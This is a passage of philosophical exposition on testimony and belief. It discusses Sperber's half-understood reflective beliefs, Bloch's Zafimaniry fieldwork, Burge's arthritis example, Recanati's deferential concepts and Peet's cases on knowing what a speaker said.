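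Sperber answers that if "belief" were used more strictly, nobody could believe a holy mystery, because churches define these as truths beyond human understanding. Anthropologists and historians would also have to find another word for much of what they study. But he says he wouldn't particularly resist a better terminology. This seems the right attitude, since Lisa's three plain beliefs are the same whichever word one uses. It also means he has no argument against someone who agrees that she has all three but denies that she has any further belief about suns.

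Sperber also needs a lower limit on how much a believer must understand, but he doesn't supply one. The tourist at the garage trusted the mechanic and could repeat his sentence in her head. If V(R) is enough, she believes reflectively that the head gasket has failed, which is hard to accept. Sperber apparently doesn't want this result, because he says that Lisa isn't repeating words without understanding, as she might repeat a Latin formula. Lisa can at least conclude that there are many suns. The hiker falls between Lisa and the tourist.

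The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum holds a view that is more radical than disquotational incontinence and would cause Sperber a different problem. As *Biased by our imaginings* explains, Mandelbaum thinks people believe any proposition as soon as they represent it, and can only reject it afterwards. On his view, anyone who reads that dogs are made of paper believes it for a moment. Mary would then briefly believe that the Earth is flat whenever she thought about Peter's opinion, and quoting an idea would do much less to keep people from believing it than Sperber supposes. But even this wouldn't put the teacher's claim into Lisa's data-base, because she can't represent that proposition.

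### Well understood but still reflective

Sperber thinks that people fully understand many of their reflective beliefs, including most scientific beliefs. His two distinctions give four possible kinds of belief, one of which he thinks doesn't exist.

| | Intuitive | Reflective |
|---|---|---|
| Well understood | Sparrows are birds | The prime factors of 9139 are 13, 19 and 37 |
| Half-understood | None, according to Sperber | The Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one |

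Most adults know what a prime factor is, but they have to calculate the prime factors of 9139 or take somebody's word for them. A few mathematical prodigies might simply see them. Similarly, a strong chess player can see that a king and two knights can't force checkmate, while a beginner who understands the claim equally well has to test one move after another.

The reason for a reflective belief can change while its content stays the same. A pupil may first believe a theorem because her teacher vouches for it, and later because she understands the proof. Something similar happened with Fermat's last theorem, the claim that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in non-zero whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Before the 1994 proof, mathematicians already believed it more firmly than most empirical claims, but only as a very well-supported conjecture. Afterwards they could use it to prove other theorems,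 and everything they had already shown to follow from it became a theorem too.

So if the pupil understood the theorem when her teacher first stated it, she already had its whole content, and she was in the taxi driver's position until the proof gave her a better reason to believe it.

A child who first hears that there are negative numbers has more to learn. In Sperber's example, she knows that people write them with a minus sign and do arithmetic with them, but they don't fit her idea of what numbers are. She accepts them because her teacher says so. After enough exercises she stops being uncertain and uses negative numbers as unthinkingly as any others. Her belief now has more content, and V(R) kept the sentence available while she learned how to use it. No exercises will do the same for a child who hears that God is everywhere. Sperber once saw a poster that read "Don't turn your back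 on God!", though the people who put it up presumably believed that God is everywhere.

### Witches, compost and rum

The anthropologist Maurice Bloch disagrees that the box in the table is empty. He says that for the Zande of central Africa, witches are as obviously part of the world as cows. Sperber replies that a belief can be entirely familiar and still rest on reasons that the believer keeps in mind. The Zande hold their beliefs about witches because they trust certain methods of divination, and they trust the methods because they trust the diviners. He sees no good parallel in their beliefs about cows.

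In 2003, Bloch held group discussions with Zafimaniry villagers in Madagascar. He recalls in *Doubting among the Zafimaniry* (2010) that they argued with great enjoyment that animals can think. They said that pigs come running when someone leaves a house with a basket of taro, because the pigs expect peelings, and that fleas hide in the seams of clothes to avoid capture. They also told him that a sleeper is as if dead and can't think, so he asked how ancestors could appear in dreams to demand rituals.

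The mood changed, and after that only senior men answered. One suggested that the spirits of other people could be active in the sleeper's head, and the others nodded as if that settled it. Then a respected old man from a nearby village joined them, contradicted the earlier speakers on many points, and used a different word for the spirits. The villagers nodded at this too, and afterwards kept using their own word.

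Sperber takes this as support for his theory. He suggests that the villagers did not doubt what they said about ancestors, but were unsure what it meant and left that to people with authority. But when Ophelia Deroy asked how he could distinguish a half-understood belief from a clear one that people hold cautiously, he agreed that nobody can tell from what people say, or fail to say, in conversation. That weakens his case considerably, since the nods and silences were most of the evidence.

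Bloch wasn't persuaded. He puts compost on his garden without thinking about who recommended it. If his cabbages fail, he asks a friend who is a biochemist, gets lost in the technical terms, and listens again when the friend tells him what to do. He compares himself to a hypothetical man who always pours a little rum on the ground for his ancestors before he drinks. The man falls ill, wonders whether he once forgot the rum, and consults a wise man, whose explanation he only half understands but whose instructions he follows. Bloch sees no important difference between the two cases. He thinks people always live in a half-understood world, and that there is nothing special about ancestors. "Scratch an intuitive belief and it becomes reflective," he wrote. He thought that a belief that seems well understood would turn out, when examined, to be only half-understood.

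Sperber accepts the first half of this, because anyone can start asking for reasons for a belief they had taken for granted. But he says it takes much more probing to show people that they don't understand what they believe. Philosophers have done this with the word "know". Someone who looks at a stopped clock at exactly the time it shows has a true and justified belief about the time, but most philosophers wouldn't call it knowledge. Yet people who have never heard of this puzzle use "know" quite sensibly when they decide whom to trust. Sperber adds that if people only half understood their surroundings, they wouldn't survive long.

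Sperber also replaces compost with a clearer example, watering plants. If gardeners heard of a society with the same climate where nobody watered plants, they would probably refuse to believe it, and would certainly expect the plants to do badly. Rum-pourers who heard of a society where nobody poured rum wouldn't be very surprised, and wouldn't infer that bad things must happen there. This is a better test than noticing what people leave unsaid, because it looks at what they infer from their beliefs. But Sperber is only predicting what rum-pourers would say, and their calm could have another explanation. A woman who takes her mother lilies every Sunday isn't worried when she hears that other people don't, because she does it for a reason she fully understands, which is that her own mother likes lilies.

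In *Opacity tasting with Dan and Maurice*, the psychologist György Gergely raised a different difficulty. He asked whether people who hold reflective beliefs because of a source have to remember that source, which young children are notoriously bad at doing. Sperber replied that they only have to go on believing that the source was a good one, whoever it was, and that the context supporting a belief can be as vague as "it is said that".

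This makes the theory more believable about children, but it also makes the dispute with Bloch harder to settle. A Zande man who believes in witches because everyone says so may look exactly like one who takes them for plain fact. The two should still differ in how far they can reason from the belief. Sperber told Gergely that inferences from half-understood premises tend to stall, because the believer doesn't know some of the premises' more direct consequences. To settle the dispute, one would have to find out whether the Zande reason about witches as easily as about cows, and neither Sperber nor Bloch offers evidence on that.

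Some evidence suggests that ordinary speakers distinguish between kinds of belief. Westra's *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* describes experiments in which Heiphetz and colleagues asked people to complete short stories with "thinks" or "believes". In some stories, a character held that aspirin was not a cure. People chose "believes" more often when the character's reason was that prayer works better than when the reason was that aspirin had failed before. Other researchers found a similar pattern with beliefs about gods, ancestors and souls in English, Fante, Thai, Mandarin and Bislama, although it was weaker in Ghana.

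That counts a little against Bloch's comparison of witches with cows. But as Westra points out, people could have two concepts of belief even if the mind had only one kind of belief, and philosophers still disagree about whether there is more than one kind. The aspirin stories also aren't evidence about half-understanding, since everyone involved knew what it meant for aspirin not to be a cure.

### What Lisa gains

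François Recanati, a French philosopher, objected to Sperber's theory in the journal article printed directly after Sperber's. He denied both that Lisa's sentence has indeterminate content for her and that her attitude to it is a special kind of belief. On his view, she has an ordinary belief in what she was told, because the word she doesn't understand takes its content from the teacher, who does understand it.

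Recanati could use the third belief on Lisa's list to object. Her data-base already contains the belief that there are millions of "suns", whatever the teacher means by the word. If the quoted word stands for whatever the teacher means, her belief is true or false depending on how many suns there are, and it's hard to see why it isn't simply a belief about suns. Sperber could reply that she can do very little with the belief. For example, she can't say whether the Pole Star is one of these "suns". But that reply is about how she can use the belief, and Recanati could accept it without giving up anything he says about its content.

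Whoever is right about that, Lisa leaves the classroom with three plain beliefs, all of which may well be knowledge, and with a sentence that she can repeat and draw a few safe conclusions from. She can't yet reason from it as freely as from "sparrows are birds". But because she accepted the sentence before she fully understood it, she can remove the quotation marks when she learns that a sun is a star, without asking the teacher to repeat it.

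Bob has a place-holder too, but he may never be able to replace it. Gergely suggested that children might treat the two sorts of sentence differently from the start, trying to make sense of negative numbers but sensing that they should not try to understand the Trinity. Sperber asked how a child could tell which was which. Some pupils come to understand a piece of science that remains obscure to others all their lives, and they can't know in advance which group they will be in. Sperber thinks this helps to explain why religious doctrines spread so well. To a child, they look like lessons that will make sense later. By the time the child finds out that they won't, perhaps in adolescence, the beliefs are firmly held.

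## Burge and Recanati on beliefs whose content depends on other people

Recanati's view of Lisa relies on the idea that other people can help determine the content of a person's beliefs. The American philosopher Tyler Burge gave the best-known argument for this idea, using the example of a man with a pain in his thigh.

### Burge's patient

Burge (1979) tells the story in three steps in *Individualism and the mental*. In the first, a man has had arthritis for years. He is intelligent and speaks English competently, and most of his beliefs about the disease are true, such as that stiff joints are a symptom of it, that it hurts more in his fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. Then his thigh begins to ache, and he tells his doctor he is afraid the arthritis has spread there. The doctor says this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation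 of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up the idea and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

In the second step, the same man lives in a slightly different community. From birth until he speaks to the doctor, his body goes through the same events. He has the same aches, hears and says the same words, and runs through the same sentences in his head. But in this community doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. Jackman, in *Individualism and Interpretation*, calls this group "tharthritis". The man picked up the word from casual conversation and reading, and he would have heard and read the same things if it had applied only to joints.

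The third step is to ask what the man in the second community believes. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he is right. But the word doesn't mean arthritis in his community, and he has no other word that does, so Burge concludes that his beliefs are about tharthritis and that he has none about arthritis. The first man has a false belief about one disease and the second has a true belief about a wider group of ailments, although they don't differ in any way a doctor could find by examining them. The doctor's correction doesn't create this difference, which would exist even if both men had died before he replied.

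Burge calls the general view anti-individualism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, this is the view that most of the mental states people use to represent the world depend for their nature on things outside the individual.

Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, notes that Burge doesn't offer the example as a proof. Someone could insist that both men meant tharthritis, in which case the first man was right about his thigh, and he and his doctor were talking about different things. According to Jackman, the American philosopher Donald Davidson took this line. Davidson thought that when the man accepted the doctor's correction, he was only changing his usage to make communication with the doctor easier.

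This doesn't fit what the man does next, which is to decide that he was wrong and start to wonder what the pain is. If he had only adopted the doctor's vocabulary, he could have gone on thinking that he had the same disease in his thigh as in his ankles, whatever doctors called it. Davidson also complained that Burge's approach was elitist, since it implies that people outside the right social circles don't know what they mean. But nobody imposed the doctor's usage on this man. He went to the doctor to find out whether he had the disease that doctors call "arthritis".

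Åsa Wikforss raises another objection. She points out that medical definitions can be mistaken, and that the second community might be a future one in which doctors have discovered that arthritis also affects the ligaments. Then the two communities would have different theories about one disease, and the man would have the same concept in both. Sawyer replies that Burge is entitled to stipulate that, in his example, the first community correctly applies the word to joints only. This seems reasonable, since people do sometimes misapply a word that everyone else is using correctly.

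The argument may still show less than Burge's followers suppose. In *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, McKinsey (1993) imagines a specialist called Arthur, who identifies arthritis through his own research in a community that has no word for it. Arthur can believe that arthritis is painful without any help from his neighbours. McKinsey concludes that Burge's example shows, at most, that a belief depends on other people when the believer's own grasp of the concept is inadequate. Burge later tried to show that thoughts depend on the surroundings even without a misunderstanding, using the example of a man who understands the word "sofa" perfectly well but suspects that sofas are really religious objects. McKinsey's limited conclusion is the important one for questions about testimony, because the listeners in question have an inadequate grasp of what they are told.

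### When to take people at their word

Burge's patient has an incomplete understanding of arthritis: he uses the concept in thought while being ignorant or wrong about what it applies to. But he can recognise the disease in his ankles, describe its symptoms, and work out most of what follows from having it. The hiker could do nothing like this with glorps. So even if Burge is right about his patient, it doesn't follow that a listener who understands almost nothing can believe what she hears.

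It is natural to take the patient's words at face value because he is generally competent in the language and accepts correction. The case can look different when a speaker doesn't accept correction. Jackman describes someone who calls stools "chairs" and keeps doing it after people have pointed out that this isn't standard. It would be perverse to say that this person falsely believes stools to be chairs, because he means something else by the word.

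Burge also recognises that a speaker can be too confused for his words to reveal what he thinks. Burge's example is a man who thinks "orangutan" is the word for a fruit drink. If this man says he had an orangutan for breakfast, he believes he had a fruit drink, and it would be misleading to report that he believes he drank an ape.

The patient's mistake is small by comparison, but there is no obvious point at which a mistake becomes too large. Jackman thinks the limit depends on the speaker's intentions. People usually intend their words to mean what others mean by them, as they show by accepting correction, but this intention can lapse if their usage strays too far from the public norm. The intention can also depend on who is listening. When the patient tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh, he plainly intends to use the word as doctors do. If he complains to his brother that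 cold weather makes his arthritis worse, he may mean only the pain in his knuckles and thigh. This is a plausible account of what he is trying to tell each of them, but it is less plausible that he stops having beliefs about arthritis when he talks to his brother.

Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, deny that a speaker has to defer to anyone. They point out that the word "deference" doesn't appear in Burge's article, and think it was a mistake to read the idea into it. They imagine someone who regards experts as cogs in a machinery of repression and refuses on principle to defer to them. She must still mean arthritis by "arthritis", because otherwise doctors couldn't disagree with anything she said about it.

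Cappelen and Deutsch also give an example of someone who refuses to use a word as other people use it, which is different from refusing to believe experts. Alfred, an anarchist, hears from his neighbours that their new baby is called Alpha. He announces that he is a free spirit and will mean whatever he wants by the name. Then he complains that Alpha screams all night. He is obviously complaining about the baby. Cappelen and Deutsch think his word refers to the baby mainly because of the chain of causes by which the name reached him. If they are right, willingness to be corrected is good evidence that someone is using a word in the common way, but people can use a word that way without being willing to be corrected.

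They also quote Burge's remark that notions such as incomplete understanding should carry "little theoretical weight". He didn't think there was a sharp line between failing to understand a concept and being wrong about the facts, so the patient's mistake could count as either.

### An ailment called "arthritis"

Recanati (2000), in *Deferential Concepts*, changes Burge's example to make it harder. A doctor tells a woman that she has arthritis, and she then tells her husband, "I have arthritis." But she has no idea what arthritis is, so she is about as badly off as the commuter who heard about her head gasket.

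The American philosopher Keith Donnellan suggested that a woman in this position believes she has some ailment called "arthritis", not that she has arthritis. On this view, her belief is partly about a word. Her sentence still means that she has arthritis, because English speakers in general settle what sentences mean, but it doesn't match her belief.

Mismatches like this happen. Thuns (2020), in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, describes a man who mixes up the words for courgettes and cucumbers, and announces that there are courgettes in the fridge when he has put cucumbers there. He has said something false, but he isn't wrong about what is in his fridge. Donnellan's reading also explains why the woman can repeat the word to a pharmacist or look it up, but can't say whether her stiff fingers have anything to do with it.

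Recanati rejects this reading, though he thinks it contains some truth. He agrees with Burge that the doctor believes and tells the woman a single proposition, that she has arthritis, and that she then believes this same proposition and tells it to her husband.

One reason to side with him is that she doesn't care about the name. Suppose she hears that from tomorrow doctors will call her condition "gout" and use "arthritis" only for a mild rash. She will no longer have an ailment called "arthritis", but this isn't good news, because she was worried about the condition itself.

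Donnellan could reply that the woman believes she has the ailment that her doctor called "arthritis" *this morning*. That stays true however the word is used tomorrow. But then the word only picks out the ailment, which is what the worry is about. Recanati's view is close to this, but he treats the doctor's use of the word as part of how the woman thinks of the disease, not as part of what she believes.

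### The deferential operator

Recanati has to explain how the woman can believe that she has arthritis if she lacks the concept of arthritis. He answers that she lacks *the* concept, the ordinary one that doctors have, but has *a* concept of it. He describes her concept by distinguishing between a concept's content and its character. The content is what the concept stands for, and the character is the rule that determines what it stands for in a given situation.

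The words "I" and "you" show the difference. "I" stands for whoever is speaking, and "you" stands for the person being addressed. When the doctor tells the woman "You have arthritis" and she says "I have arthritis", the two words follow different rules but both stand for her, so the doctor and the woman say the same thing about her. If the doctor said "I have arthritis", he would be following the same rule as the woman but talking about himself.

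Recanati thinks a borrowed word works in much the same way. He describes a mental device called the deferential operator, written Rx(s), where s is a word and x is somebody who uses it competently, either one person or a whole community. The operator turns the word into a concept with the rule "whatever x means by s". The woman's concept is therefore Rdoctor(arthritis), and it stands for arthritis because that is what the doctor means by "arthritis".

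| Who uses the word | Character | Content |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor, saying "you" | The person I am speaking to | The woman |
| The woman, saying "I" | The person speaking | The woman |
| The doctor, saying "arthritis" | The disease I have learned to recognise | Arthritis |
| The woman, saying "arthritis" | What the doctor means by "arthritis" | Arthritis |

If the woman had always lived in Burge's second community and had picked up the word from a doctor there, the doctor would have meant tharthritis by it. Her concept would then have stood for tharthritis instead of arthritis under the rule in the last row, even if everything in her head had been the same. This is how Recanati can accept Burge's conclusion about two people who are exactly alike inside.

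Recanati compares the operator to quotation marks. Sperber also thought that Lisa puts the teacher's word in something like quotation marks, but he considered the resulting thought incomplete, while Recanati considers it complete. Its rule mentions a word, as the rule for "I" mentions a speaker. But the woman isn't thinking about the word "arthritis", just as a person who thinks "I am hungry" isn't thinking about the word "I".

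The comparison is helpful, but it can make the woman look better informed than she is. Anyone who says "I" knows a great deal about the person it refers to, and the doctor can see the person he calls "you". The woman has no comparable knowledge of arthritis. She is more like a castaway who writes "You are my only hope" and sends the message off in a bottle. If a fisherman called Tom finds it, "you" will refer to Tom under the rule for that word. But it would be strange to say that the castaway had believed, before Tom found the message, that Tom was his only hope.

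Recanati answers this in an interview with Belleri and Palmira (2014), *Conversation with François Recanati*. He says that to think about a thing, a person normally has to have a relation to it that lets her get information about it, and that testimony is one such relation. The woman can find out more about arthritis by asking her doctor, but the castaway can't find out anything about Tom. So the rule alone isn't enough, and borrowing content is a little harder than the operator makes it appear.

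### Putnam's elms

Some of the best examples of borrowed words involve no mistake about what the word means. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. Yet if he had called a beech in his garden an elm, he would have been wrong. His word "elm" stood for elms because other people who could recognise the trees used it for elms. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

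In Putnam's other famous example, water, people need a different kind of help. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Ordinary people would need a chemist to tell them that it wasn't water. But on Earth they can easily tell water from gin or olive oil. Recanati says that these people have an ordinary concept of water, which stands for the stuff in the lakes and rivers around them. The chemist also has a scientific concept. Someone like Putnam, who needs help identifying elms even in his own garden, has neither kind of concept for elms, only a deferential one, with a rule like "the kind of tree that people here call an elm". For elms, all three kinds of concept would stand for the same kind of tree.

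According to Putnam, whether a deferential concept is enough for understanding a word depends on the word. English speakers expect each other to be able to tell tigers from leopards, but not elms from beeches. So knowing only that elms are trees is enough to understand "elm", but knowing only that tigers are large cats isn't enough to understand "tiger". By this test, the commuter probably understands "head gasket" as well as most people who aren't mechanics, but the standard is low, and meeting it doesn't help her with her car.

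### Where deference has to end

Putnam's method works only if somebody else can recognise elms. If everyone used "elm" to mean whatever other people meant by it, the word wouldn't stand for any kind of tree. Recanati calls this requirement the Groundedness Thesis. A person can borrow a word from someone who has also borrowed it, but the chain must end with someone who uses it without deferring to anyone else.

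Thuns recounts an example from Andrew Woodfield, the British philosopher to whom Recanati was replying. The members of a sect believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened" beings, but neither they nor their guru knows what this means. The rule "whatever the guru means by it" is clear, but it gives the term no content, so the members haven't said anything true or false about either man. Luther's charcoal burner was in a similar position, since he believed what the church believed and the church believed what he believed.

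People may not be able to tell whether they are in this position. In the interview with Belleri and Palmira, Recanati says that he began his career as a follower of Jacques Lacan, the famously obscure French psychoanalyst. He became so good at imitating Lacan that he was invited to speak at Lacan's seminar, but he couldn't understand his own writings and depended on Lacan to tell him whether he was on the right track. On Recanati's later theory, whether those writings meant anything depends largely on whether Lacan knew what he was talking about. If Lacan did, the young Recanati had real beliefs that he couldn't explain. Otherwise he was like a member of the sect, though it would have felt the same to him.

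Woodfield thought that chains of deference need not end. Several scientists working on one disease might each defer to the others about different aspects of it, so that none of them is the final authority. Recanati replies that this is a different kind of deference, because the scientists all have an ordinary concept of the disease and depend on one another for further facts. The Groundedness Thesis applies only to people who depend on others to determine what they are talking about.

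Another of Woodfield's examples raises the question of whom a listener defers to. A boy called Alf hears from his schoolteacher that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. A synecdoche is a figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole, as in "all hands on deck". But the teacher wrongly uses the word for metonymies in general, which include phrases like "the crown" for the king. Then a linguist tells Alf that Cicero used very few synecdoches, and Alf accepts this. Alf has obviously changed his mind. But if he first meant what the teacher meant and later what the linguist meant, then he used to believe that Cicero was fond of metonymy and now believes that Cicero rarely used synecdoche. Both beliefs could be true, so on this account he hasn't changed his mind.

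Thuns deals with this by distinguishing two kinds of deference, following work by Philippe De Brabanter and colleagues. Alf defers *epistemically* to his teacher and then to the linguist when he takes their word about Cicero. He defers *semantically* to experts on rhetoric in general, who settle what "synecdoche" means. Similarly, a patient may take her doctor's word that she has arthritis, but by "arthritis" she means the disease that medicine calls by that name. Even if her doctor was good at spotting the disease but had many wrong ideas about what it is, she would still have been talking about that disease.

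This is an improvement on Rdoctor(arthritis), and Recanati can accept it because he allows x to be a community. It also separates the listener's reason to believe the sentence, which she gets from the speaker, from the sentence's content, which the community supplies.

Thuns then argues against the Groundedness Thesis. Even a whole community of experts can be wrong about what a thing is. People once thought that fire was an element and whales were fish, but the words kept their meanings when people discovered these mistakes. Experts still disagree about "justice" and "democracy". Thuns thinks that a defender of the thesis would have to say that everyone defers to ideal future experts. That seems unacceptable to him, so he rejects the thesis.

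But nobody has to accept that consequence for fire and whales. Recanati requires only that somebody can pick out ordinary examples without help, and sailors who thought whales were fish could still point to a whale. The same answer works for Cappelen and Deutsch's example of quotation. One of them was once on a plane with all the world's experts on quotation, and they rightly say that if it had crashed, people could still have used the word "quotation". But everyone else who can recognize a quotation would still have been alive. "Justice" is a harder case because people also disagree about the examples. They agree about a few, such as not hanging a man for his brother's crime, and this may be enough to keep the word from being like "alpha-enlightened".

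### Woodfield's duck

Woodfield accepted that something like the deferential operator exists, but thought that people use it only in rather special cases. One of his examples is a diner in Prague who knows no Czech, points at the menu and says, "For lunch I shall have 'kachna'." The diner knows that he doesn't know what the word means (it means duck), and deliberately uses it to mean whatever the restaurant means. Burge's patient, by contrast, thinks he knows what arthritis is, and uses the word without any thought of quotation marks. Woodfield concluded that conscious deference and imperfect mastery are different things.

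Woodfield also pointed out that people master words by degrees. A child who learns what a duck is may go through many stages between knowing nothing and knowing enough. But the operator is either there or not, so Woodfield couldn't see how anyone could gradually drop the quotation marks. The learner would have to switch from one mental symbol to another at some moment, and nothing in the way people learn words suggests such a moment.

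Recanati grants both points. He first considers saying that the operator is absent in ordinary cases, but that the mind treats any word it can't interpret as if the operator were there. This would allow gradual change, because the word would stay the same while the learner connected it with more and more of her other concepts. But the proposal conflicts with his principle that every symbol in a thought must have at least a character from the start. A meaningless symbol can't enter a thought and be interpreted later, because there is no thought until the symbol has an interpretation.

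Recanati's final view is that the public word *is* the concept. When the woman picks up "arthritis" from her doctor, she acquires a concept just by adding the word to her vocabulary, and that concept's content comes from other people. She doesn't attach the word to a concept or put it in quotation marks. Later, when she has learned what an arthritic joint looks and feels like, she acquires a second concept, and the two merge. Recanati compares this to meeting someone and realising that he is the man one saw the other day. He says he doesn't know how the merging works, but he has no doubt that it can be gradual.

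This deals with the first objection quite well. The diner uses the operator and the patient doesn't, although the words they borrow get their content by the same rule. Villanueva Fernández (2006), in *Ascriptions with an Attitude*, similarly distinguishes deliberate deference, where a speaker shifts to somebody else's usage for the occasion, from default deference, where he just speaks the common language. The answer to the second objection is less complete. Recanati moves the gradual change from the quotation marks to the merging but doesn't explain the merging. Still, there is no longer reason to think it must happen all at once.

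The revision also makes concepts very easy to get. Recanati quotes Ruth Millikan, who mentions African dormice and then tells her readers that she has just given them a concept of African dormice, if they didn't already have one. They can now wonder what the animals are like. This is convincing because her readers know what a dormouse is and where Africa is. They would have much less to wonder about if they knew only that some things are glorps. The tourist at the garage can't even wonder what a head gasket is, since she couldn't pick the words "head gasket" out of the stream of sounds.

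### What borrowed content is worth

If Recanati's account covers the hiker, then she believes that every glorp is a mulk, just as the botanist does. "Glorp" was the local name for a small brown mushroom and "mulk" meant anything poisonous, so on that account she believes that these mushrooms are poisonous, even though she may be cooking some to eat.

People who know that death caps are deadly sometimes eat one because they don't recognise it, and they stop if somebody tells them what it is. But the hiker would go on eating if somebody told her "Those are glorps". So it may be true to say that she believes the mushrooms are poisonous, but that would be a poor guide to what she will do. *Two concepts of belief* (1999) distinguishes a use of "believes" that covers whatever a person believes, whether or not she knows she believes it, from one that treats her as an authority on her own beliefs.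 The hiker can have her belief about the mushrooms only in the first sense, since she would be astonished to learn that she had it.

McKinsey makes a similar complaint about Burge. If Burge is right, there are two very different ways to make it true that someone believes arthritis is painful. She can understand what arthritis is, or she can belong to a community that has a word for it. The philosopher Brian Loar had already observed that a patient and his doctor might both believe this while having beliefs that seem quite different. McKinsey suggests that anyone who wants to keep the two apart can add the words "with complete understanding of the concepts involved", although he doubts that Burge's view is right. But complete understanding is too strong a requirement. The taxi driver knew perfectly well what the mechanic had told her, even though she couldn't read the test results and might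 well be wrong about some unusual kind of head gasket.

Recanati could reply that a belief's content is not meant to predict behaviour by itself. If a woman's sleeve is on fire, she thinks "I am on fire" and rolls on the ground, while her husband thinks "You are on fire" and fetches a blanket. Their thoughts have the same content, but they act differently because the characters, or rules for determining that content, differ. In the same way, the hiker and the botanist share a content but think of it under different rules. The hiker's rule is "whatever the botanist means by 'glorp'", and thinking of the content that way does not stop her from eating a glorp.

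That is a good reply, but Recanati concedes a lot to Donnellan in making it. To explain what the hiker does, he has to appeal to the rule, which contains the same information about words that Donnellan took to be her whole belief. The two therefore agree about how she will act, including what she will bet on and which mushrooms she will eat, and disagree only about whether she also shares a belief with the botanist.

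Sharing it does matter somewhat, mostly to other people. The friend with the basket of glorps learns from the hiker exactly what the botanist knew, which is easier to explain if the hiker believed the proposition she passed on. The woman with arthritis benefits too. In his interview with Belleri and Palmira, Recanati describes a concept of a thing as a mental file in which a person stores what she learns about it. When the woman hears on the radio that cold weather is bad for arthritis, and reads in a leaflet that exercise helps, she can put both in one file with the news that she has it. The radio, the leaflet and the doctor all use the word for the same disease, so the information she collects will all be about that disease. She may eventually have a pretty good idea of what is wrong with her.

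But a member of the sect can open a file on alpha-enlightenment and fill it with the guru's remarks for years. Donnellan can describe the woman's progress almost as well, since she could just as easily collect facts about "the ailment called 'arthritis'". On either account, she can do very little with the doctor's sentence on the first day, and most of its use to her comes from what she learns afterwards.

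## How much must a listener understand in order to know?

Suppose Recanati is right, and the woman with arthritis believes exactly what her doctor told her. Her belief is true, and her doctor is honest and competent. She might still not *know* that she has arthritis if she understands the diagnosis too poorly.

### What counts as intelligible

Burge, a non-reductionist about testimony, argued in *Content Preservation* (1993) that a person may accept anything that someone presents as true and that is intelligible to her, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, pairs this principle with another of Burge's, that people may assume they have understood what they seem to understand. If Alice says that Bob is on his way to the party, another guest may believe that she said so, and may then believe that Bob is coming. Both principles rest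 on reliability, since in normal conditions people are good at working out what others are saying, and what others say is mostly true.

Burge at first concluded from this that a listener could sometimes learn something a priori, meaning that her justification wouldn't depend on her senses, even though she had to hear the words. By 2011 he had given up this claim, which the acceptance principle doesn't need, and he now thinks that the justification for believing testimony always depends partly on experience.

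If testimony must be intelligible to give knowledge, we need some account of "intelligible". If it were enough that the listener *seems* to understand, then someone who thinks an orangutan is a fruit drink would find a zookeeper perfectly intelligible when he says he has lost one. She might be justified in believing that he has lost a drink, but she wouldn't know it, because he hasn't. But requiring the listener to be able to explain every word correctly would be too strict. Burge's patient had a wrong idea of arthritis, and he still learned from his doctor that he didn't have it in his thigh.

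On the reading that best fits Burge's appeal to reliability, the listener must be good at arriving at the right content. The commuter can do this by taking the mechanic's words to mean what they would mean if she said them herself. But so can any English speaker who hears Longworth's example "Ptarmigans lour," which means that certain Arctic grouse look dark and threatening. Most English speakers don't understand that sentence by any ordinary standard. If the acceptance principle covers them, it allows them to know that ptarmigans lour without knowing whether ptarmigans are birds.

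### Knowing what the speaker said

A natural further requirement is that the listener know what the speaker said. Peet (2018), in *Testimonial Knowledge Without Knowledge of What is Said*, quotes an argument for it from Anna-Sara Malmgren, one of Burge's critics. If a woman learns from John that it is raining and is asked how she knows, she will say "John told me." That is part of her reason for believing it, and it seems to be a good reason only if she knows that John said so. Goldberg, who also accepts the requirement, worries that a listener who didn't know what the speaker had said would have believed the same thing even if the speaker had said something else.

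An example from Brian Loar seems to support the requirement. Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see every morning on the train. The same man is now being interviewed on television, but neither of them recognises him. Smith says, "He is a stockbroker," meaning the man on television. Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train. Jones has gained a true belief about the right man from Smith, but he has misunderstood Smith. Both would recognise the misunderstanding if Jones asked whether Smith had guessed the man's job from what he reads on the train.

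Loar concluded that a speaker and a listener must think of the person they are discussing in similar ways. In *Loar's Puzzle, Similarity, and Knowledge of Reference*, Onofri argues that this requirement is too strong. In one of his examples, a hotel security guard sees on a blurred video that someone is following a new guest, and texts the guest, "You are in danger." The guest had glanced at the same video and decided that the man being followed was somebody else. The guard thinks of the guest as the man in the video, and the guest does not think of himself that way, but he still understands the text and leaves.

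Onofri thinks that Jones is right by luck, like the person with the stopped clock. Jones has a true and perhaps justified belief about whom Smith meant, but he doesn't know whom Smith meant.

Presumably Jones doesn't know that the man on the train is a stockbroker either. If the man on television had been someone else, Jones would have believed the same thing about his fellow passenger, for no good reason. This fits the requirement well. But Jones could easily have been wrong both about whom Smith meant and about what the man on the train does for a living. To find out which kind of luck kept him from knowing, we need a case in which the listener could easily have been wrong only about whom the speaker meant.

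### The chip and the murderer

Peet describes two such listeners. He assumes that a speaker says something only if she intends to say it, and that a person knows something only if she couldn't easily have been wrong about it.

In the first case, a mad scientist has put a chip in the brain of Sally, a car enthusiast. Whenever she is near a fuel-efficient car, the chip is randomly set either to do nothing or to make her say "That is a fuel efficient car", unless she is going to comment on the car's fuel efficiency anyway. She is out walking with Matt when she sees such a car. She hesitates because she doesn't know whether he is interested in cars, then on a whim says, "That is a fuel efficient car!" She means it, and Matt believes her. But the chip was set to make her speak, so he would have heard the same words if she had decided to keep quiet.

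Matt couldn't easily have been wrong about the car, since the chip only ever produces the sentence near fuel-efficient cars. He could easily have been wrong that Sally intended the remark, though, because she very nearly didn't speak and he would have thought so anyway. Peet concludes that Matt knows from Sally's testimony that the car is fuel efficient, without knowing that she said so.

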